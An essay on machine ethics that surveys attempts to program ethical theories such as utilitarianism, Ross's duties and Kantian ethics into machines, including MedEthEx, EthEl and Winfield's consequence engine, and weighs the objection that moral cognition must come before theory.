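# Programming ethical theories into machines, and the objection that moral cognition comes first

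## What machine ethics sets out to do

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. Most of its researchers come from computer science and philosophy, and they want to build machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing how to act. A machine that makes decisions on moral grounds is an artificial moral agent, and it can count as one even if nobody could sensibly hold it responsible for what it does.

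Computer ethics concerns how people ought to use computers, for instance whether an employer may read its staff's email. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe machine ethics as extending that inquiry to what the machines themselves do. In their example, Colin Allen drove from Texas to California, and a petrol pump near the Pacific coast rejected his credit card. The card company's computer had flagged his account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases in between. Whether the company should track its customers' purchases at all is a question for computer ethics, while machine ethics concerns how the program ought to weigh the risk of fraud against the risk of stranding an honest driver. Allen, Wallach and Smit admit that a tank of fuel matters little, but an automated medical system that refused someone a life-saving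 operation would raise the same kind of question.

Allen and his co-authors doubt that careful engineering is enough, because hundreds of engineers may work on separate components of one machine, possibly without any one person understanding how the whole will respond to a new situation. Machines are blameless, but they can still harm people. A toaster that catches fire is not to blame, yet it endangers everyone in the house.

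Researchers in machine ethics favour examples from nursing. Suppose a robot in a care home brings medicine to a mentally competent adult, who refuses it. The robot can accept her decision, come back later to remind her, or notify a doctor. Anderson and Anderson programmed a small humanoid robot to handle a version of this case, which they describe in *Robot Be Good* (2010). The case helps show what the field's distinctions mean in practice.

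### Moor's four kinds of agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four senses in which a machine might be an ethical agent. Writers still use his categories. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, asks whether they remain useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine must hand over the right amount. It also checks the customer's balance and often limits daily withdrawals.

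An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor thought such machines were still futuristic, so he took his example from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before they act, which require them to avoid harming humans or allowing them to come to harm, to obey humans, and to preserve themselves, in that order of priority. A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human, and he names no machine of this kind.

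The care robot could be an implicit or explicit agent, depending on its design. If its designers gave it a fixed instruction to remind the patient three times and then call a nurse, it is an implicit agent. This is feasible for simple machines. Wendell Wallach, a Yale scholar of technology and ethics, told Yale Scientific that the designers of a limited care robot can foresee a refusal and program the response directly. If the robot instead works out whether to ask again based on the seriousness of the missed dose and the patient's right to decide, it is closer to an explicit agent. The boundary is not sharp, because a fixed instruction with enough special cases starts to look like a principle. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

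The field's target is the explicit agent. Moor considers full agents too ambitious a goal, at least for now, and implicit agents too modest. The Andersons give two practical reasons for building explicit agents. Programmers cannot anticipate every decision a robot will face, so they need a principle general enough to apply to new situations. The robot can also cite that principle when somebody asks for a justification. Moor puts great weight on justification too. People disagree about ethics, so comparing a robot's verdicts with human verdicts is an unreliable test of its competence, and he thinks the reasons it can offer are better evidence.

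One worry is that nothing without consciousness could do ethics. Moor replies that a chess program lacks consciousness and still plays well, because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. This reply is fair but limited. As Allen, Wallach and Smit point out about engineering in general, a good chess computer wins games, but nobody has a comparably clear specification of good behaviour for a machine with many purposes.

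Moor's definition also leaves open how an explicit agent gets its ethics. A programmer might write it in, but Moor allows that a neural network might acquire it through training, and in 2007 he required only that the agent have, "or at least act as if it had", general principles. So a designer could share Moor's goal and still reject installing a theory as the way to reach it. The Andersons, by contrast, want an actual principle inside the program.

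### Four theories and one patient

A normative theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Four families of theory come up often in machine ethics, and they have rather different implications for how the care robot should act.

*Utilitarianism*, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest net good for everyone it affects. The robot would estimate the benefit of the medicine and the harm of going without it, weigh these against the patient's distress at being pestered, and choose the option with the best total. Her refusal counts only to the extent that overriding it would make someone worse off.

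In *Kantian ethics*, named after Immanuel Kant, an act is permissible only if one could will that everybody follow the principle behind it. A robot that hid the pill in the patient's soup would act on the principle of deceiving people for their own good, which Kantians would hardly accept as a universal law. On this view, her refusal limits what the robot may do, even if the pill would help her.

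*Pluralist duties* come from W. D. Ross, who thought that there are several basic duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it in a given situation. Philosophers call these prima facie duties. In the Andersons' version of the case, the robot has duties to benefit the patient, to prevent harm to her and to respect her autonomy. Ross gave no formula for settling conflicts among duties, so the designer has to find one.

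*Virtue ethics*, which goes back to Aristotle, begins with character. Applying it means considering what a kind, honest and sensible carer would do. Such a carer might notice that the patient is frightened of side effects, and sit down to talk with her. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, observe that the field has mostly favoured utilitarianism and duty-based theories over virtue ethics. They think this is because virtue is hard to translate into rules or calculations.

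These differences can matter less in practice than they seem to. If the medicine is a vitamin pill, a defender of any of the four could tell the robot to leave the patient alone. The Andersons rely on this sort of agreement. They hold that most ethicists would agree about most particular situations in the narrow settings where robots are likely to work, and that machines should not make autonomous decisions where there is no such agreement. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves the robot without guidance in the cases where we might most want a theory.

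### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

The usual vocabulary for turning an ethical theory into a working machine comes from *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach that surveys strategies for building artificial moral agents.

In *top-down design*, the programmer encodes an ethical theory or a list of duties, and the machine uses it to rank its options. The care robot would have its utilitarian sum or its set of duties before it met a patient. Allen, Wallach and Smit find two difficulties with this approach. The principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all. Some also look computationally intractable, because the consequences of an action have no natural end. For example, it is unclear whether the robot should consider only the patient's blood pressure tomorrow or also how the patient's daughter will feel next month.

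In *bottom-up design*, the machine learns from cases or experience. The designer sets up an environment that rewards appropriate behaviour, modelled on biological evolution or a child's upbringing. A designer might reward the care robot across thousands of simulated refusals until its responses resembled those of good nurses. Wallach thinks such methods combine different kinds of input well but are hard to steer towards an explicitly ethical goal. He and his co-authors add that raising children is not a very reliable way of producing moral adults, and they question how reliable the same process would be for machines.

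Génova and colleagues object, more basically, that bottom-up design only appears to do without a theory. Somebody has to decide which behaviour is appropriate, and they think a moral theory is at least implicit in that decision. Somebody surely does have to decide, but it is less clear that the decision needs a theory. An experienced nurse can tell a good response from a bad one without being able to state the principle that separates them. Her judgment may still rest on a principle, but that claim needs an argument.

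*Hybrid design* combines the two. The designer might give the robot its three duties at the start and let it learn from cases which duty should take priority when they conflict, roughly as the Andersons did. Colin Allen, in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), describes human moral agency as a hybrid too, with processes that often run on different time scales. People can ask some questions before they act and return to others afterwards, hoping to respond better next time. Allen thought designers were then a long way from building anything so sophisticated.

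### From a magazine article to a field

The field's prehistory is mostly science fiction. Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, tired of plots in which the robot turns on its creator, and first set out his three laws in a 1942 story. Waldrop (1987) opened *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine*, with Asimov and his laws. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, so people should think explicitly about which values those were. He called for a theory and practice of machine ethics. In their own timeline, the Andersons credit J. Storrs Hall with introducing the term "machine ethics" in 2000, but Waldrop had already used it in 1987.

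Little work followed immediately. In 1991 the computer scientist James Gips compared approaches to building an ethical robot, and in 1992 the philosopher Peter Danielson published a book on virtuous robots for virtual games. The field gained momentum in 2004, when the Andersons presented a mainly utilitarian paper on the foundations of machine ethics at a workshop of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence research. A year later the society devoted a symposium to machine ethics. *The Status of Machine Ethics*, a 2007 report on the symposium, describes computer scientists and philosophers trying to clarify the nature of an emerging field.

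Researchers at the field's first large meeting already disagreed about whether machine ethics should start from an ethical theory. The programme (AAAI, 2005) includes a plan for a mobile robot that runs on utilitarianism, a paper on deontological (duty-based) machine ethics and another on ethical robots that reason in a formal logic of obligation. It also includes a paper on modelling human moral faculties and one on particularism, the view that good moral judgment does not depend on general principles.

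Two books then gave the subject a settled structure. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) organised the research around top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. They aimed at what they called functional morality, which requires a machine to regulate its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect, but not to be conscious. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* approved of this standard because a higher one would have excluded artificial moral agents from the start. In 2011 Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics*, a collection edited by the Andersons that grew out of the 2005 symposium.

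### The dispute

In the theory-first approach, the designer starts by putting a normative theory into computable form. Other parts of the machine supply the facts to which the theory applies.

Critics reply that supplying the facts is a large part of the moral work. Before the care robot can apply any theory to a refusal, something has to recognize that the patient who turns her face to the wall is refusing, that she is frightened and not merely stubborn, and that her fright matters. Wallach himself asks how a system would know that it was in a morally significant situation. People can recognize such things long before they learn any ethical theory. The critics conclude that designers should take a cognition-first approach, in which they first understand and build the capacities behind moral judgment, then use normative theory to set standards for the result and correct it. Allen, Wallach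 and Smit had already described such an outlook in 2006, on which making a moral machine is "a problem of moral psychology, not moral calculation".

The cognition-first approach differs from bottom-up design, since a designer can train a robot to copy the verdicts of good nurses without learning anything about how nurses reach them. The capacities that moral theories presuppose may not be enough by themselves, because a skilled manipulator also notices when a patient is frightened. A defender of theory will ask how, without a theory, we can judge that the nurse uses this knowledge well and the manipulator uses it badly. It therefore remains open whether a machine first needs a moral theory or these capacities.

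## The case for programming a theory, and the systems that did it

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have argued for the theory-first approach since 2004 and built several programs to show that it can work. Other researchers have tried to program Kantian ethics, the laws of war and the doctrine of double effect into machines, or have worked out how one might do so. These systems are a better guide to the approach than general argument, because they show what the programmed theory does and what people had to do first.

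### What an explicit principle is good for

The Andersons care a great deal about justification. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which gives the views of eight researchers separately, they insist that an ethical principle should drive everything an autonomous machine does. The machine can then cite its principle, and people can examine the agreed cases from which each clause came. A program that merely gives correct verdicts provides neither the principle nor the cases. The Andersons liken this difference to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting merely in accordance with it.

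Marcello Guarini came to value principles while working with neural networks, which seem to do without them. He trained a small network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, and it gave plausible answers to a variety of new cases. But he thought a moral agent must be able to question the cases its designer trained it on, since no designer is perfect. People seem to need principles to revise their moral beliefs, for instance to work out what separates two similar cases.

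The Andersons also value consistency. According to the introduction to their 2011 collection, Susan Anderson allows that a machine's theory may be incomplete but regards consistency as essential to rationality. People often abandon their principles when carried away by emotion, whereas a machine can apply the same principle every time. The Andersons' method is meant to expose inconsistencies during training. If ethicists recommend different actions in two cases with the same description, either the description omits something relevant or its scale is too coarse, and the designers must find out which.

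Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to the same set of responses, doubts that trust requires perfect consistency. We trust other people because of how they usually act, even though none of them is perfectly consistent. Consistency also guarantees little by itself, since a care robot that overrode every refusal would be perfectly consistent.

One argument for programming ethics into machines is that they could be more impartial than people. The Andersons agree with the philosopher Eric Dietrich that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group. A machine need not have this bias, so a well-made one might behave better than most people and even set them an example. But its designers and owners still have their own interests, and an explicit principle may be easy to change. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who builds ethical robots for research, reports in Poulsen and colleagues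 that he and Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by altering less than one line of code. The robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, which makes them easy to inspect but also means an attacker has to change the code in only one place.

The Andersons' last argument is that programming ethical theories benefits ethics itself, because programmers have to make precise the terms that philosophers can leave vague. They like to quote Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest." They think Ross's theory of prima facie duties shows the need for this precision. Suppose you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, and a friend to whom you owe a favour rings to say that her car has broken down. You have a duty to keep your promise and a duty of gratitude to your friend, and Ross offers only intuition for deciding between them. In *How Machines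 Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons object that people may have no intuition about such a case, or different ones, and that they tend to stress whichever duty suits them. Susan Anderson became interested in machine ethics partly because she hoped computers could help to find a principle for deciding between conflicting duties.

This last argument would hold even if nobody ever used an ethical robot, but supporting it requires an example of a program from which ethicists have learned something.

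### Adding up pleasure

Act utilitarianism, which applies the utilitarian test to each act separately, is probably the easiest theory to program. Its most popular version takes pleasure to be the good. The Andersons implemented this version in Jeremy, a program they named after Bentham.

For each possible action, the method needs a list of the people affected and three numbers for each person. These are the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale such as −2 to 2, its duration in days, and its probability. The program multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds the results:

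Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected.

Suppose the patient in the care home refuses a painkiller, and that a second reminder would certainly persuade her to take it but would probably annoy her. If she goes without it, she has an even chance of two days' severe pain, and her daughter will worry if she is in pain. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

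| Action | Patient | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 × 2 × 0.5 = −2.0 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Remind her again | −1 × 1 × 0.6 = −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The robot reminds her, because −0.6 is greater than −3.0. If the chance of pain is only 5%, accepting the refusal scores −0.2 for the patient and −0.1 for her daughter, or −0.3 in total. The robot then leaves her alone.

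The Andersons think a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because people tend to guess at the total instead of calculating it, give extra weight to themselves and their friends, and overlook some of the available actions. This is plausible, but the hard part of the example was choosing the numbers to put into the calculation. The verdict depended on whether the chance of pain was 50% or 5%, and on somebody's decision that severe pain counts for twice as much as annoyance. The Andersons concede that getting this information is a considerable challenge, but they treat that challenge as separate from the ethics, since a human utilitarian would need the same information.

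In their survey of the field's systems, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) record no evaluation of Jeremy. The Andersons themselves regard utilitarianism as only a starting point. It can justify sacrificing one person for a greater total good, and it has trouble accounting for what people deserve, because that depends on their past actions and utilitarians consider only future consequences.

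### MedEthEx and the refused antibiotic

The Andersons prefer Ross's kind of theory. In their program W.D., the user enters how much each action would satisfy or violate each duty, and the program picks the action with the highest weighted sum, but somebody still has to choose the weights. MedEthEx (Medical Ethics Expert) instead uses a principle learned from cases.

MedEthEx handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a doctor recommended, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses the same three duties as the care robot, here called respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (not causing or allowing harm) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). The Andersons took these duties from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Each option receives a score on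 each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong satisfaction, with 0 meaning that the duty is not involved.

In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, but these are unlikely to be severe, and he understands the consequences of refusing. The Andersons score the two options as follows:

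| Option | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

They say medical ethicists would accept his decision. But simple addition favors trying again, which totals 1, over accepting, which totals 0. This illustrates why the program needs a principle for balancing duties as well as a list of them.

It finds one by inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples. A positive example is a pair of options with the better one first, and swapping the two makes a negative example. The program begins with the hypothesis that every option is better than every other, which is too general. It then adds and refines clauses until the hypothesis covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The clauses set minimum values for the differences between the two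 options' scores.

The Andersons gave the program four cases and their reversals. They drew the correct answers from a 1989 discussion of similar cases by Buchanan and Brock. The program arrived at the principle that a doctor should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

Now suppose another patient refuses the same antibiotic because he has confused it with a drug that once made his brother ill. Because he is mistaken, accepting his decision scores only +1 for autonomy, and the other scores stay the same. The program subtracts the scores for accepting from those for trying again, which gives −2 for autonomy and +2 for each of the other duties. In the religious case the difference for autonomy was −3, so a clause that requires at least −2 separates the two cases. This patient's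 decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm, so under the principle the doctor should try again.

The dilemma has 18 possible profiles of scores, and the Andersons report that the principle gives the right answer in all 14 that they did not use for training. This is a good result, but the test is small. The natural way to count the 18 profiles is as combinations of two levels of autonomy, three levels of harm and three levels of lost benefit. On that count, a much cruder rule, to challenge every decision that is not fully autonomous, would agree with the learned principle in 16 of the 18. The two rules would differ only where no harm is at stake and the patient has little or no benefit to lose.

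The Andersons believe that nobody had stated the principle explicitly before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments. They also say that it fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. Both claims may be right, but the fit with Ross's view makes the discovery less surprising. The program seems to have made a piece of medical common sense precise, which somewhat supports the hope that programming will benefit ethics.

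People had already supplied most of the ethical content. They chose the dilemma, the duties and the scale, and they provided the right answers for training. The doctor answers MedEthEx's questions about a new case, and the program converts the answers into scores and outputs a verdict with the principle that supports it. But much of the difficult work lies in judging whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and somebody has to do that before the program can score the case.

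EthEl, a related program for elder care, uses the same principle to decide when to remind a patient about medication and when to report a refusal. An overseer, probably a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and the number of hours until that harm would occur, along with similar figures for the benefit of taking it. As the hours pass, the program raises the scores for reminding the patient or notifying the overseer, and acts when the principle favours doing so. MedEthEx, by contrast, only gives advice. The Andersons had to assume that notifying an overseer is morally similar to a doctor's trying again. This is reasonable, though a patient might resent being reported more than being asked again.

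### Maxims, vetoes and forecasts

Kantian ethics looks promising for programmers because Kant offered a test, and in 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers considered how a machine might apply it. The machine would turn a maxim, the principle behind an intended action, into a universal law. It would then classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, and check whether the new law contradicted the principles already accepted.

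If every carer hid pills in soup, patients would stop trusting their soup and the trick would fail. A machine can detect this contradiction only if it has information about how people behave once they expect deception. Powers recognised that his machine would need a theory of common-sense reasoning, including rules that allow for exceptions. It would also need a reason for keeping its old maxims when a new one conflicted with them, because being older is a weak reason to prefer a maxim. His proposal was a feasibility study, so there was no machine to test, and a programmer would still have to supply the common sense and the rules of priority.

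Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor* has a narrower job, which is to suppress lethal action by autonomous weapons when it would break the rules. Arkin could take those rules from the international laws of war and the US Army's rules of engagement, where lawyers and officers had already settled what the governor should forbid. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe three components that accompany it: one constrains the robot's behaviour in line with the rules from the start, another can tighten the constraints but not loosen them, and a third handles the interaction with human operators. Arkin illustrated the design with example scenarios, which can show how it is supposed to operate but not how often it would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

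Winfield and his colleagues built a more consequentialist device, the *consequence engine*, and tested it on small wheeled robots. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each available action and scores the predicted outcome for everyone involved. In one example, an agent scores 0 if it stays safe, 4 if it is in a collision and 10 if it falls into a hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on with its normal safe actions. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human. It may therefore block the path of someone heading for a hole, although it would normally avoid a collision, because a collision scores as less dangerous than a fall.

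Other robots played the humans in the trials. With one "human" in danger, the ethical robot diverted it from the hole every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended on noise, which of them moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them.

Trials like these cannot show that the engine always picks the best option. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rebuilt it so that they could verify it by model checking, which uses software to check whether a property holds in every possible run of a program. In one test, they gave the engine four abstract actions and assigned them every possible combination of outcomes. They proved, for example, that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole unless it predicts the same outcome for every other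 action.

They also checked a simplified version of the rescue, with two humans on a grid of 25 squares. They proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, it would never later believe that the human had fallen into the hole. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and by the time it could tell that the second human was in danger, the hole lay between them.

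The engine applied its priorities correctly, but one of the humans still usually ended up in the hole. Although the proof covers the choice among the predicted outcomes, a rescue also depends on what the robot detects, how early it detects it and where it is standing. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system looks only one action ahead, rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, and relies on ethical priorities that someone outside the system has already decided.

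Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalised the *doctrine of double effect*, which judges acts that have both a good and a bad effect by the agent's intentions as well as the outcomes. The standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for her pain, knowing that it may shorten her life. The doctrine permits this if the act is not wrong in itself, the doctor intends only the relief, the patient's death is not the means of relieving her, and the relief is important enough to justify the risk. A doctor who gave the same dose in order to kill her would act wrongly, even if the result were the same.

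Jeremy could not tell the two doctors apart, because it considers only pleasure and displeasure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a formal logic that can express what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends, and they supported their work with logical proofs, which show that a conclusion follows from the description of a case. Someone still has to specify which acts are wrong in themselves and how good or bad each effect is, and a machine that worked with human doctors would have to find out what they intended.

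### The pattern across 48 machines

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for implemented systems and proposals detailed enough to implement, and selected 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. About half the proposals use a single type of ethical theory, usually duty-based or consequentialist, and roughly a quarter combine types. None uses virtue ethics alone. Most are top-down, and only about 10% rely purely on learning. The survey required explicit sensitivity to ethical considerations and excluded purely theoretical work, so it is a good guide to what theory-first designers had built by 2020 but a poor guide to AI as a whole.

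There is little evidence that the machines work. More than half the papers report no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Of the rest, about half test the system against an outside standard and half offer a formal proof. In one test, a military model by Reed and colleagues, tuned on human judgments, performed at the level of human experts. In another, Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, a program that retrieves relevant principles and past cases in engineering ethics, did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. The field had no shared benchmarks for comparing such results.

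Nearly 35% of the machines explain their output, which is surprisingly few given how much the Andersons emphasize justification. Most designers had therefore not yet delivered one of the main advantages of the approach. This does not refute the Andersons, since many of the systems were prototypes, and an expert can inspect an explicit rule even if the program offers no explanation.

Only 27% of the machines process their input automatically. For the rest, a person first has to prepare the case, for example by turning it into logical statements or a row of numbers. Much of the field's success has therefore been with cases that a person had already interpreted.

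### Describe, apply, derive, act

These systems use different ethical theories, but they all model moral judgment in the same way. The machine, or someone on its behalf, describes the situation and the available actions. The machine applies a principle to that description, derives a verdict, and then acts or advises a person who will. The introduction to the Andersons' 2011 collection compares this process to chess. A chess program represents the position and the legal moves, assesses the moves by how well they serve the goal of checkmate, and works out the best one. An explicit ethical agent would do the same with a moral theory in place of that goal.

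The systems differ slightly, but in each one the principle operates on a description that already exists. MedEthEx gives a verdict and leaves the action to the doctor. Arkin's governor allows or forbids actions that other parts of the robot generate.

This first step is easy in chess, where a few symbols describe everything about a position that the rules require. No such notation exists for a patient who has pushed her tray away. The Andersons would answer that describing the situation is a general problem for AI research, and that a machine will not behave ethically, however much information it has, unless something in it uses that information ethically. The second point is right, because a robot could record every detail of the patient's distress and do nothing about it.

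The description still involves ethical judgment. Whether a refusal counts as +1 or +2 for autonomy depends on whether the patient's fear is irrational, whether her family has put pressure on her and how much she needs to understand. People who agree about all the medical facts can still disagree about the score. In the example of the misunderstood antibiotic, that one score decided whether the doctor should try again. The division of labour the Andersons recommend may still be a sensible way to organise research, but it puts some of the moral judgment outside the part of the machine that contains the theory.

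### Whose theory?

One difficulty that machine ethics researchers have themselves raised is that moral philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so a programmer who picks one is taking sides.

The Andersons answer by pointing to particular cases on which ethicists agree. They argue that relativists dwell on contested issues such as abortion and forget settled ones, such as the wrongness of slavery. Designers can base a theory for machines on what ethicists agree on and update it as ethicists resolve more questions. Where disagreement persists, trying to score the duties should at least reveal what the disagreement is about. Two ethicists who disagree about a patient might find that they give the same weight to autonomy but differ over how well he understood his illness.

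Tolmeijer and colleagues object to the rule that machines should not act alone where ethicists disagree, because declining to act is itself a moral choice. If we keep autonomous cars off the road until ethicists agree about every emergency, we lose the chance to prevent accidents that the cars might have prevented. This is a good objection to a blanket ban, but it is weaker in the care home, where a robot can call a nurse in uncertain cases.

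A deeper weakness of the appeal to consensus is that the consensus can be wrong. People now broadly agree that slavery is unacceptable, but Tolmeijer and colleagues note that much of the world once broadly agreed that it was acceptable. A program that learned its principle from the respectable opinion of that time would have been wrong, despite being consistent and transparent. The Andersons' willingness to revise the theory helps only if someone can recognise that the accepted cases are mistaken.

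Other researchers avoid choosing a single theory. Some combine theories, for example by consulting utilitarian considerations only when rules conflict. Just under 10% of the surveyed papers describe frameworks that let the user install whichever type of theory they prefer. These frameworks are useful for comparing theories, but the user still has to choose one.

### Would a Kantian machine be unethical?

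Ryan Tonkens raised a stranger difficulty in 2009. He argued that building a truly Kantian machine would violate Kantian ethics.

White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, sets out the argument as a dilemma for engineers who try to build a machine with the rationality and freedom that Kant required of a moral agent. If they fail, the machine will always need human direction and will not be a Kantian agent. If they succeed, the machine will deserve respect as an end in itself, but they will have created it merely as a means to their own purposes, which Kant's categorical imperative forbids. The machine would also have a claim to rights and equal membership of the moral community, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to grant.

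Tonkens also sees a problem with freedom. He thinks a Kantian agent must be able to act wrongly, whereas machine ethicists want a machine that reliably acts well. On his view, a machine whose programming determines everything it does lacks free will, and making it obey Kantian rules perfectly would make it less like a Kantian agent.

One reply is that machine ethicists never needed a Kantian agent in this full sense. In Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Fabio Fossa reads Tonkens as criticising the idea of machines that are full and responsible moral agents, while leaving room for tools that carry out tasks within moral constraints. The Andersons also do not want full agents. They prefer machines that cannot choose to act unethically, and would blame any failure on the people who designed and built them. Powers defended a similar view in 2011, that a right act is equally right whether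 a person or a machine performs it.

This seems to me too quick if it means giving up nothing.

The reply saves the project, but it weakens the Andersons' comparison with Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting merely in accordance with it. A machine without freedom cannot act from duty in Kant's sense, even if its output clearly cites its principle. The Andersons can still make the practical argument, which does not depend on Kant, that a machine with a principle is easier to question and correct.

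White, by contrast, accepts the burden that Tonkens places on anyone who would give machines rights. He sets out to argue that Kantian ethics requires us to create fully autonomous artificial agents, and that the right kind of machine would deserve membership in the moral community. This addresses Tonkens's challenge directly, but it commits machine ethics to a far more ambitious goal than building a robot that responds well when someone refuses medicine.

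### Learning reasons from feedback

Researchers have recently tried to keep the benefits of explicit principles in machines that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program discovers by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the result usually contains no principle that anyone could inspect. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds an inspectable "reason theory" that derives obligations from morally relevant propositions about the situation. The agent learns this theory as well as its ordinary task, which it learns from rewards, and it pursues the task in ways that meet those obligations.

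The agent learns its reason theory from feedback on particular cases, so the designer does not have to write out the whole theory in advance. Dargasz presents a first implementation and initial experiments, but these are too limited to show how well the method would work outside a simple test environment. The design answers the complaint that a learning machine cannot give reasons for what it does. Like MedEthEx, though, it depends on a source of feedback that can already identify the cases the machine gets wrong.

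## The argument that this reverses the order of explanation

Critics of the theory-first approach say that it gets the order of explanation backwards, because philosophers build moral theories out of responses that people already have. This objection conflates several questions about what explains what, though many people find it convincing.

### Three questions about one decision

Suppose that a nurse brings the medicine this time. The patient refuses it, and the nurse decides to leave her alone for the evening. Suppose too that the nurse decides correctly. We can then ask:

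- What *makes it right* to leave the patient alone?
- What *caused* the nurse to judge that it was right?
- What *justifies* her judgment, in the sense of giving her good reason to believe it?

A normative theory is an account of what makes an act right. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute characterises consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, as holding that outcomes can be ranked as better or worse without using the idea of a right action, and that the value of an action's outcomes fully explains why it is right or wrong. Value therefore comes before rightness in the order of explanation, but this is not a claim about anyone's thoughts. If utilitarians are correct, leaving the patient alone is right because it produces the most good, even if the nurse has never thought about the total good.

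The cause of her judgment is a question for psychology. Perhaps she saw the patient's expression, or remembered someone else who had looked like that. To justify her judgment, she might cite the patient's right to decide, the small harm of one missed dose, or her own long record of reading such situations correctly. Whether she is right is a separate question from what moved her or whether she can justify her judgment. A nurse could do the right thing from a poor motive, for example by leaving because her shift is ending. She could also reach a correct judgment without any justification, by tossing a coin.

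Theory-first designers use one theory for all three purposes, starting from an account of what makes acts right. Anderson and Anderson hold that designers must settle on a theory, or at least an approach to ethical decision-making, before they can make ethical decisions computable. The machine can then output its principle as a justification, and because the principle is part of the program, it also causes the verdict. The critics are mainly concerned with causes. They think a theory rarely causes people's verdicts, and in that respect the order really is reversed, because the machine starts with the kind of theory that the nurse reaches only at the end, if at all.

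This argument does not show that the designers have made a mistake. In *A moral companion*, Wilks cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's distinction between two projects called "machine ethics". One is to make a machine reproduce the decisions that we classify as ethical, and the other is to model the reasoning people use to reach them. If people do not reason as the ethical theories describe, that alone defeats only the second project. Engineers built pocket calculators without first finding out how children learn to add. If moral machines need something that calculators do not, the critics have to explain what it is.

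### The argument in five steps

No critic states the whole argument in one place, but several have supplied parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Theory-first design derives a machine's moral judgments from a normative theory.
2. In people, judgment and concern come first, and theories systematise them.
3. A theory guides only an agent that already notices what matters and is moved by it.
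4. So a theory installed without those capacities yields matching outputs in foreseen cases, but not moral responsiveness.
5. So designers should first understand the capacities, and use ethics to oversee what they produce.

Moral responsiveness here means roughly what Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, calls sensitivity to ethical concerns. It is a robust and reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately.

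The critics can cite the philosopher John Gray to support their claim about people. According to Wilks, Gray thinks people do not calculate rules or consequences before they act, contrary to the assumption in ethics textbooks. He thinks they are more like Lao Tzu's wise man, who sees a situation and acts rightly without making a choice. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy made a related complaint in the online discussion of Colin Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). Allen had written about machines that follow moral principles, and Dancy replied that this put "a piece of optional theory" into the statement of the problem. A machine needs to pick the option that best fits the situation, and Dancy thought people do this without a set of principles.

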